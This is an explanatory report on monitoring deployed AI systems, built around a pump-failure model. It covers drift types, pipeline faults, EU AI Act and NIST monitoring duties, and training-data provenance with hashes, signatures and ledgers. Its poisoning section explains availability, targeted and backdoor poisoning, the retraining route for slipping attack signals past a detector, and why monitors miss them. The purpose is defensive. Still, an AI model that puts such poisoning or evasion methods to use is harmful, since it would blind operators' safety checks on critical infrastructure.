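# Monitoring deployed AI systems and tracking training data to detect manipulation and drift

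## What can go wrong with an AI system after it goes into use?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system, once or continuously, after it goes into real use. Software teams monitored their programs long before modern AI, but AI adds the difficulty that a system that passed its tests can later go wrong even though nobody has changed its code. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any kind of measurement as monitoring once a system is at least partly in operation. It argues that monitoring is needed because tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

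### A model that predicts pump failures

Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, used data from a centrifugal pump at a petrochemical company in Qatar. Five sensors logged its vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current every minute. For each hour of readings, the researchers computed each sensor's mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and slope, which gave 25 inputs, x. The correct answer, y, was the state of the pump a few minutes later, "Normal" or "EarlyWarning".

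A learning algorithm takes many past pairs of x and y, the training data, and adjusts a rule f so that f(x) matches y as closely as possible on those pairs. Here the best rule for predictions five minutes ahead was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the 25 numbers, and the trees' votes determine the prediction. The researchers trained the forest on 75% of the data and tested it on the rest, where it caught 27 of 39 early warnings and raised a false alarm on 18 of 119 normal cases.

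That score estimates how the rule performs on average over P(x, y), the joint distribution of readings and answers that produced the test data. If the live pump keeps producing data from the same distribution, the score still applies, within sampling error. With only 39 warnings, that error is about 15 percentage points either way, and probably more because overlapping hours of readings are not independent. If the distribution changes, the score may be badly wrong for the new data. Everyone who deploys a trained model therefore assumes, knowingly or not, that the distribution will stay the same.

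To check that assumption, a team needs a baseline, also called reference data, to compare with what arrives live. A baseline is trusted data or a trusted performance record, such as held-out test data or data from an earlier period when the model did acceptably well. The team also needs ground truth, or labels, which are the correct answers it checks outputs against. Ground truth can depend on the data used to define it. Alghtus and colleagues labelled a pump's vibration readings by thresholds instead of waiting for the pump to break. They labelled a reading an early warning when it passed 1.65 mm/s, the 95th percentile of the pump's own history, and critical when it passed an engineering limit of 5 mm/s. Recomputing that percentile on the next year's data would produce different labels for the same readings.

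From here on, we use a simpler model for a fleet of pumps, where x is a pump's sensor readings and y is whether that pump fails within a week.

### How the data can change

The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) describes which pump readings occur, and P(y|x) is the probability of failure given those readings. P(y) is the overall probability of failure, and P(x|y) describes the readings of failing and healthy pumps. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, pairs P(x) with P(y|x) and P(y) with P(x|y), and classifies changes by which term in a pair changes while the other stays fixed.

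Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs. For example, cooling water warms up in summer, which raises every temperature reading in the fleet by a few degrees. If the same readings still imply the same risk, so that P(y|x) is unchanged, statisticians call this covariate shift. The model may still perform well. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) illustrates a case in which the data shift within each class but the old boundary between the classes remains valid, and warns that a detector that monitors only the inputs could then trigger needless retraining. The model may also perform badly if its training data included so few hot days that its predictions for them are close to guesses.

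Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the input. Suppose the maintenance contractor switches to a cheaper bearing, and a vibration of 3 mm/s, harmless until now, becomes a sign of imminent failure. The readings look the same as last year's, but the old rule for interpreting them is now wrong. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that run alongside physical equipment, lists changed process settings, ageing equipment, variable materials and new operating regimes among the causes, and says the change can be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Wear causes gradual drift. According to *BALLAST* (2026), a study of defences for industrial control systems, maintenance guidance treats the slow loss of pumping efficiency as an expected operating condition,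 not a fault.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, the operator lengthens the maintenance interval, and the share of pumps that fail in a given week rises from 2% to 6%, but failing pumps look the same as before. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of failing pumps and 15% of healthy ones vibrate strongly. The inputs then barely change, with the share of all pumps that vibrate strongly rising from about 16% to 18%. But the share of those strongly vibrating pumps that are about to fail rises from 9% to 23%.

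The figures also show that label shift changes P(y|x), which makes it easy to mistake for concept drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes the two by the readings within each class, which keep their old distribution under label shift but not under concept drift. A team can check this only if it has enough labelled cases in each class, and failed pumps are probably scarce.

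Real equipment rarely shows only one kind of drift. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested a model built on 2015 data from an industrial testbed against data recorded up to 2019. False alarms increased, which the paper attributes to wear, changes in the environment, and sensors that had aged or been recalibrated. If only the inputs had drifted, recalibrating the model with 2017 data should have helped, but it did not help much. The paper takes this as indirect evidence that the relation between readings and answers had also changed, though recalibration can fail for other reasons.

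### What causes the change

The summer heat, the new bearing and the longer maintenance interval were all real changes in the world, and the data reflected them accurately. The usual remedy is to retrain or recalibrate the model on newer data.

A second cause is a fault in the data pipeline, the chain of sensors, networks and software that carries a reading from the pump to the model. For example, if a network gateway drops messages and the software downstream fills the gaps with zeros, the model receives a flow of zero from a pump that is running normally, just as it would if the pump had stopped. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true value x from the recorded value x\*. A change in the world alters P(x, y), while a pipeline fault alters P(x\*|x), which describes how the true value is recorded. The model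 receives only x\*, so a pipeline fault can look exactly like concept drift even though the physics of the pump is unchanged. A worn sensor is also a pipeline fault, which explains why reviews of drift often list sensor degradation next to changes in the equipment itself.

Mistaking a data fault for a real change in customers can make estimates of a model's performance less accurate. Leest and colleagues took a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave, and estimated its F1 score (a measure between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) without current labels. One standard estimation method assumes that the customers have changed. When they had, its estimate was off by 0.01. When the researchers instead simulated a broken table join that zeroed the activity data for half the rows, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming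 that nothing had happened. This is a single example with simulated faults, but retraining on the output of a broken pipeline would be a similar mistake. The right response in that case is to repair the pipeline.

The third cause is tampering. Someone may falsify live readings to fool a finished model, which specialists call evasion, or alter the data the model learns from.

### Poisoned training data

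Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. The standard vocabulary comes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. Its current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft successor that focuses on attacks against AI agents, and is taking comments until December 18.

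Poisoning happens during training, but deployed models are also at risk when they are retrained, which is the usual way to correct for drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial plants whose operators often retrain attack detectors on recent operating data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who can influence those data can train the detector to treat as normal the signals that a later attack will produce.

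The taxonomy sorts poisoning by its aim:

- Availability poisoning lowers accuracy across the board, until the model is useless. The pump model starts to miss failures and raise false alarms everywhere. Early cases from the 2000s include poisoned spam filters that began to block legitimate mail.
- Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen cases. The model works for the whole fleet except pump 7, for which it never predicts a failure. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.
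- Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In image recognition the trigger might be a small white square; for the pump it would be some unusual pattern in the readings, upon which the model answers "healthy" whatever the state of the machine. The attacker has to reach both the training data and, later, the live inputs.

NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. An attacker can use it for any of these aims, and it matters most where many parties contribute updates to a shared model.

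What a monitor can detect depends largely on the attacker's aim. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it degrades them so much. Targeted and backdoor poisoning barely change them. In a fleet with 200 failures a year, one extra missed failure at pump 7 lowers the share of failures caught by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from chance. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in normal operation doesn't reduce accuracy until someone uses it.

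### Why ordinary software monitoring misses these faults

Operators of ordinary software track whether a service is available, how fast it responds, how much traffic and computing capacity it handles, and how often it returns an error. These checks can miss problems in a machine-learning system. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. If the pump model receives a row of false zeros, it will still return a failure probability between 0 and 1, on time and in the right format. No error appears in any log because no program has crashed. Rao and colleagues' NIST publication divides monitoring into six categories and places the usual checks under "operational". Whether the system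 still works as intended comes under a separate category, "functionality", and needs its own measurements.

It is hard to say how common such silent failures are. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53% of the verifiable public incidents it examined as silent. The figure covers only failures that someone noticed and made public. That is less likely to happen with a silent failure than with a crash, so the true share may well be higher.

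### Four things a team can watch

A team can measure a model's training data, its inputs, its answers, and what happens afterwards. Each measurement catches some faults and misses others.

| What the team watches | For the pumps | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past readings and failure records | Poisoned or corrupted records, before the model learns from them | Anything that changes after training |
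| Live inputs | Today's readings against the baseline | Data drift, broken sensors and pipelines, crude tampering | Concept drift that leaves the readings as they were |
| Outputs | Share of pumps flagged each week | Input changes large enough to move the predictions | Wrong answers in the usual proportions |
| Outcomes | Which pumps actually failed | Label shift, concept drift and other losses of performance | Targeted errors, unused backdoors, anything too recent to have an answer |

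A model's outputs may not reveal that its predictions have become less accurate. The rule f is fixed between trainings, so if the readings keep their old distribution, the predictions do too. After the switch to the cheaper bearing, the model flags the same share of pumps as before, and only the pump failures show that it is flagging the wrong ones. Live inputs, by contrast, can change without much effect on performance. Leest and colleagues observe that engineers use input drift as a stand-in for lost performance although the two correlate only weakly: a failed join that blanks a whole group of columns might do little harm, while a short delay in one important feature may do a great deal.

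Practitioners tend to monitor the signals that are easy to collect. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. Participants discussed summary measures of predictions in six sessions, of model inputs in five, of outcomes in four, and of the source tables that supply the data in only two. Seven sessions are too few for percentages, but Naveed and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review. Most monitoring takes place around the moment of prediction, and none of the 94 sources they reviewed covers a production system from end to end.

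Outcomes are the only direct evidence that the model is right, but they are also the hardest evidence to get. They arrive a week late for the pumps and take months for a loan. Sometimes acting on a correct prediction prevents the outcome that would have confirmed it, a problem that came up in three of the seven focus groups. If a technician replaces a bearing because of a warning and the pump keeps running, the log shows a predicted failure that never happened, but not whether the warning was false or the repair prevented the failure.

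## What do risk-management frameworks ask of teams that run AI systems?

The main frameworks for managing AI risk all call for teams to keep measuring a system after it goes into use. Most are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is a law, but its monitoring duties cover only some systems and mostly start in December 2027 or later. These documents rarely specify which statistical test to run, how large a change should raise an alarm, or how often to check.

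### The voluntary frameworks

In the United States, teams usually start with NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" applies at every stage and covers the organisation itself, including its rules and who is responsible for what. For each system, the team works out what it is for and what could go wrong ("map"), tests and tracks those risks ("measure"), and acts on them ("manage").

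Each function is divided into numbered items, and five of these items deal directly with monitoring. Under GOVERN 1.5, an organisation should plan how it will monitor and review its risk management, who will do it and how often. MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring how the system functions and behaves in production, and MEASURE 2.7 covers evaluating its security and resilience. Under MANAGE 2.4, someone must have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan, with ways to collect users' feedback, respond to incidents, override the system and eventually retire it.

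For the fleet of pumps, the operator would have to name an engineer to watch the model and decide in advance who may turn it off. But the operator could claim to satisfy MEASURE 2.4 either by comparing the sensor readings with the baseline every hour or by counting missed failures once a year.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns monitoring. NIST has not set out a replacement for version 1.0, though in April 2026 it published a concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure. After an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST began to replace "AI" on its pages with "SI", for "super intelligence", so anyone looking for the next version should search for both abbreviations.

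NIST is preparing a separate document on attacks, including data tampering. The document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), sets priorities for AI within NIST's general cybersecurity framework, which is also voluntary. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence and withstanding attackers who use AI. The comment period for this preliminary draft ended on January 30, 2026. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but the preliminary one still appears to be the latest. Although the profile is voluntary, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark when they judge whether a company took enough care.

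ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. It is also voluntary, but an organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies. To comply, the organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep the results as evidence. The auditor can therefore check that the pump operator chose a method and followed it, but certification does not show that the method would detect a bad bearing.

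### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as border control and parts of critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component in a product covered by the existing laws listed in Annex I. Most AI falls into neither group. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials estimated when they drafted the Act that 85% of systems would face no requirements.

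Whether the pump model is high-risk depends on its purpose. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the "digital omnibus", amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose makers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that its maker sells as protection against burst pumps would probably meet that definition, but one that helps a water utility schedule repairs more cheaply probably would not.

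Suppose it falls inside. The Act then separates the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Here the provider might be a software company and the deployer the water utility. Leaving aside Article 10, on training data, five articles concern monitoring. In the Act's 2024 text, the three that apply to the system's design and everyday use are as follows:

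- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise when the system has become risky or has changed substantially, and must support later monitoring.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system must maintain over its life. The provider has to state the accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning and to respond to it.
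- Article 26 applies to the deployer. The utility must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must notify the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

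Six months, one of the few numbers in these articles, may be too short a period for checking performance. In the earlier example, where 2% of pumps fail in a given week, a fleet of 50 would have about 26 failures in six months. If the model caught 70% of them, the sampling error would be roughly 18 percentage points either way, so a fall to 60% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

Article 72 makes the provider responsible for longer-term monitoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in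 the technical documentation.

The software provider may struggle to get those data because only the utility knows which pumps broke. Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers where relevant, but the two companies could disagree about whether that includes a complete list of failures. A contract could settle this, and the provider would be wise to write one before the first pump goes online.

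### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the time limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which could include a failed water supply. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows.

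The European Commission issued a draft form for these reports in September 2025 and invited comments on it (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, European Commission, 2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, also describes interim reports every four weeks, a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution and a five-year record-keeping period. Article 73 itself includes none of these three details.

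All the time limits start when someone becomes aware of the incident. If a model fails silently, that may never happen, because the utility may attribute a burst pump to bad luck and report nothing. The duty to report therefore depends on monitoring that can connect a failure with the model.

Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities of an incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Automatic retraining can conflict with this rule because it replaces the model involved in the incident. A team that retrains every night would need to keep each old version and its training data.

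### When the EU duties start

The omnibus postponed many of these duties, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready in time. Articles 12, 15 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to products under Annex I. Separate rules for machinery are due to apply by the later date.

Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The omnibus moved the date for three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, where the general date of August 2, 2026 still applies. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both articles as applying to Annex I products from that date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives the same date. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

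The later dates seem more plausible because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply yet, and neither do the requirements that providers must check their systems against under Article 72. The amended Article 111 also supports this reading. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the Chapter III date, the Act (apart from its bans) applies only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. On this wording, hardly any system now in use could require a report under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The Commission's FAQ still gives older dates for existing systems, so the regulation is the more reliable source for teams.

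Under the exemption, a provider can put a pump model on the market in 2026 and go on selling it for years without any of these duties, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption can therefore cover models that nobody has changed for years, which have had the most time to drift. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design. According to the Commission's answers, the evolution of a system has no legal consequences in principle, but a substantial modification may require a new assessment.

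### What practitioners told NIST

NIST has also asked people who monitor AI systems what makes the work hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao and colleagues, catalogues problems. It is not binding and doesn't recommend methods.

The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from US federal agencies, and another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society. The third had 157 participants, including companies that host models, companies that deploy them and outside evaluators. NIST puts the number of outside experts at about 200. Meanwhile, the team reviewed papers that described monitoring in real use or improved the methods for it, starting with 23 and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

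The resulting scheme has six categories of monitoring, including the functionality and operational categories described earlier. The other four cover how people and the system work together (human factors), attacks and misuse (security), breaches of laws and rules (compliance), and wider effects on people (large-scale impacts). For the pump model, drift and missed failures come under functionality, and poisoned data comes under security.

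The problems that participants raised under functionality were mostly about method. They worried less about what to measure than about how to measure it well. Three of these problems recur throughout the monitoring of data and performance:

- Drift. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They also asked what happens to drift monitoring when a team reacts quickly to its own alarms. If the pump operator retrains the model after each alarm, the model and perhaps the baseline keep changing, and slow drift may never stand out.
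- Missing ground truth. Participants lacked good sets of correct answers to compare live outputs with. One of the reviewed papers describes such labels as often late, expensive or impossible to get.
- Baselines and thresholds. Participants asked whether anyone had recorded how well a system performed at the start. Without that record, a team cannot say how far performance has fallen, or set the size of deviation that should trigger a review.

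The timing of checks was just as unsettled. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked. Others wanted to know whether to monitor on a schedule or in response to particular events, and how often to re-evaluate a system. One of the reviewed papers raises the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when a team may stop evaluating. Some participants said it was unclear what to do about an anomaly. The questions of who should monitor and who should fix any problems found came up several times.

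Monitoring also faces practical obstacles. It costs money and needs trained staff, and participants said customers may not pay for it. Logs can contain personal data, so recording more may invade users' privacy. Companies have little reason to publish their failures. One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur.

These are opinions, mostly from invited specialists. NIST did not record the workshops, so its quotations come from notes. It counted the statements in each category, which shows what people talked about but not how many teams lack a baseline or how often a missing one has caused harm. The publication concentrates on generative AI, but the three problems above apply just as much to a model that predicts pump failures. The problem with labels may be worse for such a model, since pumps rarely fail.

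### Do the frameworks leave too much open?

The missing numbers matter because two teams can follow the same framework and end up with very different protection. Suppose that two operators each monitor 25 inputs to the pump model and compare every input with its baseline once a day. The first uses a statistical test with a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 5% of the days when nothing is wrong. If the inputs vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on such a day is

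1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%

or about 264 days a year. The second operator sets the rate for each input at 0.1%, and gets false alarms on about nine days a year. Real sensors tend to move together, so both totals would probably be lower, but the gap would remain large. The second operator pays for the quiet with a longer detection delay, since a small change must persist or grow before it crosses the stricter threshold. Both can truthfully report that they monitor their inputs daily.

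The defence of the frameworks is that no single threshold suits every use. A simple calculation supports it. Suppose an inspection costs c, an unexpected failure costs L, and an inspection always prevents the failure. If the model gives a pump a probability p of failing, an inspection is worth its cost when

p × L > c, or p > c / L

If an inspection costs €500 and a failure costs €20,000, the operator should inspect any pump whose risk of failure exceeds 2.5%. If a standby pump reduces the cost of a failure to €2,000, the threshold rises to 25%. A regulator who set one threshold for both cases would cause either missed failures or wasted inspections. The best interval between checks also varies, because a fault that destroys a pump in an hour requires more frequent checks than slow wear does.

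Naveed and colleagues likewise hold that thresholds and alarm priorities depend on a system's goals and setting, and that engineers, domain experts and managers have to set them together. EU lawmakers have also moved toward flexibility. The AI Act originally empowered the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The omnibus removed that power so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. But Rao and colleagues' participants said that when every use has its own metrics, it becomes harder to build monitoring tools that work for all uses.

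The defence is a reason to let teams set their own thresholds, but not to let them leave those thresholds unstated or untested. A rule could let the pump operator choose the threshold and still require the operator to give a written reason for it, state the smallest change that the monitor must catch, and run a trial to measure the monitor's false alarm rate and detection delay. Article 15 already works somewhat like this for the model itself, since the provider chooses the accuracy metric but must declare the result. Article 72 has no such requirement for the monitor.

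### How little anyone has tested monitoring tools

Leaving the choice to teams would be less of a concern if they could pick from methods with a good record in practice. One participant in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools on offer. The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that few people have, at least in public. Of its 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are "gray literature", such as practitioners' and vendors' own publications. An approach or a tool appears in 78 of them:

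| How the source evaluated its approach or tool | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or in a controlled setting | 24 | 31% |
| In live production | 9 | 12% |

An offline evaluation typically replays stored data, sometimes with faults that researchers have inserted. It can show that a monitor catches a simulated broken sensor, but it reveals much less about whether engineers will still read the alarms after six months or whether faults in a real plant resemble the simulated ones. The review found the gap especially wide for generative AI, where most of the evidence comes from gray literature and vendors' claims.

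The other 69 approaches may still work. Companies may test their monitors without publishing the results, and a vendor's guide is unlikely to include a formal trial. The review also covered only monitoring in production, so it would leave out laboratory studies of drift detectors that never mention a deployed system. But a team choosing a method can rarely find a published test under conditions like its own.

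Naveed and colleagues also found that software already does much of the observing and detecting, while people still do much of the configuring of monitors and the investigating of and responding to alarms. Configuring a monitor includes choosing its threshold and interval. The frameworks thus leave open choices that depend heavily on each team's judgement, and Rao and colleagues' participants said that people qualified to make them are hard to hire.

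### What a team would have to keep

Few of these documents specify the exact records that would prove compliance. The table below lists the evidence that the pump model's provider or operator would probably need. For the EU duties, it assumes that the model is high-risk and that the later starting dates apply to Articles 72 and 73.

| Duty | Does it bind? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Assign roles and schedule reviews (NIST framework, GOVERN 1.5) | Voluntary | Names of those responsible, review dates and decisions |
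| Monitor the system in production (MEASURE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1) | Voluntary | The monitoring plan, the baseline, each threshold with the reason for it, dated results |
| Be able to switch the system off (MANAGE 2.4) | Voluntary | Written shutdown criteria, records of drills and real shutdowns |
| Evaluate security (MEASURE 2.7, Cyber AI Profile) | Voluntary; the profile is still a draft | Results of simulated attacks, records of who could change the data or the model |
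| Run a management system for AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | Voluntary, with optional certification | Chosen methods and timetable, monitoring results, audit reports |
| Log events (AI Act, Article 12) | Law from December 2027 or August 2028 | Time-stamped readings, predictions, errors and model versions |
| Maintain accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Same dates | Declared accuracy and metrics, repeated measurements on labelled live data, tests against poisoning |
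| Monitor as a deployer (Article 26) | Same dates | At least six months of logs, checks on input data, warnings to the provider |
| Monitor as a provider (Article 72) | Probably the same dates | The monitoring plan, failure records from deployers, analyses of continued compliance |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Probably the same dates | When someone first became aware, the causal analysis, an unaltered copy of the model, the reports |

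## How is the quality and origin of training data tracked?

Provenance is the record of where data came from and how people and programs processed it before training. A pump operator, for example, can use it to trace a series of bad predictions to a batch of data from a faulty sensor. Quality needs separate checks, because a file with a complete provenance record can still contain many errors.

### What governments and standards ask for

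In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This voluntary guidance is for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including owners of critical infrastructure such as a water utility with a pump model. It recommends that they take data from reliable sources, log the path the data follow and check repeatedly for tampering. It also lists missing metadata, unrepresentative samples and unintended duplicates as risks.

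Article 10 of the EU AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems and starts on the same dates as Articles 12 and 15. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable practices for data origin, labelling, cleaning and finding gaps. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary on the same page omits both qualifiers, so providers should rely on the article itself. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used, so readings from a petrochemical plant in Qatar might not be enough for a waterworks in Finland. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, applies the same criteria to labels.

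Neither document explains how to measure completeness or representativeness. ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in November 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), names 23 quality characteristics for data used in machine learning and describes measures for them. An older general standard, ISO/IEC 25012, has 15, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The new standard keeps all of these except confidentiality and adds nine, including representativeness, balance and similarity. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a European standard dating from 2025, but that status alone does not mean that complying with it proves compliance with Article 10.

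### Putting a number on quality

Four of the properties that these documents name come up constantly in practice:

- Completeness is the share of expected values that are present.
- Consistency means that the data don't contradict each other. A pump with zero flow and a motor drawing full current is suspicious.
- Representativeness is how well the data match the conditions in which the model will work. A batch from June alone says little about winter.
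- Duplication is the presence of repeated or nearly repeated records. It has no heading of its own in ISO/IEC 5259-2, but the NSA guidance warns that it can make a model fit its training data too closely.

Most of the standard's measures are simple ratios, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain. The score is

X = A / B

where B is the number of items that a requirement applies to and A is the number that meet it. Suppose that 50 pumps each produce one row of 25 values per hour. A month of 31 days gives 37,200 rows. If 2% of the values in each column are missing, every column scores 98% for completeness. But if the gaps fall independently, only 0.98^25, or about 60%, of the rows are complete. Both figures are correct, and a supplier would probably prefer to report the first. If the software fills the gaps with zeros, both scores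 rise to 100% and the data get worse.

Jung and colleagues say that practitioners hardly use the ISO measures because the standards leave out the difficult part. For example, one measure counts "syntactically accurate" values without explaining how to decide whether a value is accurate. Teams instead write their own checks in validation tools such as Great Expectations or pandera, and the results are hard to compare. Jung and colleagues built a library of 20 measures that can learn limits, such as a normal range for each column, from clean reference data. As they added errors to test datasets, the scores fell steadily, and so did the performance of models trained on those data. The method still depends on the reference data being clean, because if they include readings from a faulty sensor, the library may treat the faulty readings as normal.

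### One batch, from sensor to training run

Suppose the operator wants to retrain the pump model on May's 37,200 rows. Following the NSA guidance, the operator first records the source of the data: which pumps and sensors produced the readings, when technicians last calibrated the sensors, which units they use, and who exported the file. If the manufacturer later recalls a sensor, the operator can find every affected row. But if a technician swaps a sensor and forgets to log it, the record will attribute the new sensor's readings to the old one.

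Next, the operator computes a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, while any change to the input gives a hash that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the operator hashes the file again in June and gets the same result, the file is almost certainly identical to the one from May.

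A hash detects accidental corruption as well as tampering, but it does not show what changed or why, so a harmless change of file format looks the same as an attack. An intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it.

A digital signature protects against that second problem. The engineer who approves the batch has two very large numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that hash. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. A certificate authority, a trusted organisation that vouches for the owner of a public key, makes it harder for the intruder to pass off a false key as the engineer's. The NSA guidance also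 recommends signature schemes that a future quantum computer could not break. None of this helps if someone steals the private key or the engineer signs bad data.

The operator then checks the data against the schema, the agreed list of columns with their types, units and permitted ranges. Suppose the permitted temperature range is 0 to 120 °C and a software update switches the gateway to Fahrenheit. A pump at 60 °C is then recorded as 140 and fails the check, but a pump at 20 °C is recorded as 68 and passes. Range checks catch gross faults but miss plausible errors, including those that an attacker has kept within the limits. A check across columns can catch more, such as the false zeros in the flow readings of pumps whose motors are running. Statistical searches for poisoned examples look for subtler patterns.

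Next, the operator removes duplicates. Hashing each row finds exact copies, but if the gateway resends a message with a new timestamp, the two rows have different hashes. To find these near-duplicates, the operator has to compare the readings and decide how similar they must be to count as copies. Copies are especially harmful when they appear in both the training data and the test data, because the test then partly measures what the model has memorized. But an idle pump can produce nearly identical readings for days, all of them real. If the operator deletes most of them, the batch no longer represents how the fleet runs.

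Cleaning changes the file, so the May hash no longer matches. The NSA guidance advises storing lasting changes as new entries and recording them in an append-only ledger, a log that accepts additions but no edits. An entry might hold the hashes of the file before and after cleaning, the version of the cleaning script, the time, and the signature of the person responsible. One common design also links the entries:

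h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Here H is the hash function and h(n−1) is the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the whole ledger could recompute the chain, so someone outside the team should hold a copy of the latest hash. The ledger records a bad cleaning step like any other, and the operator can then find and undo it if the earlier version of the data still exists.

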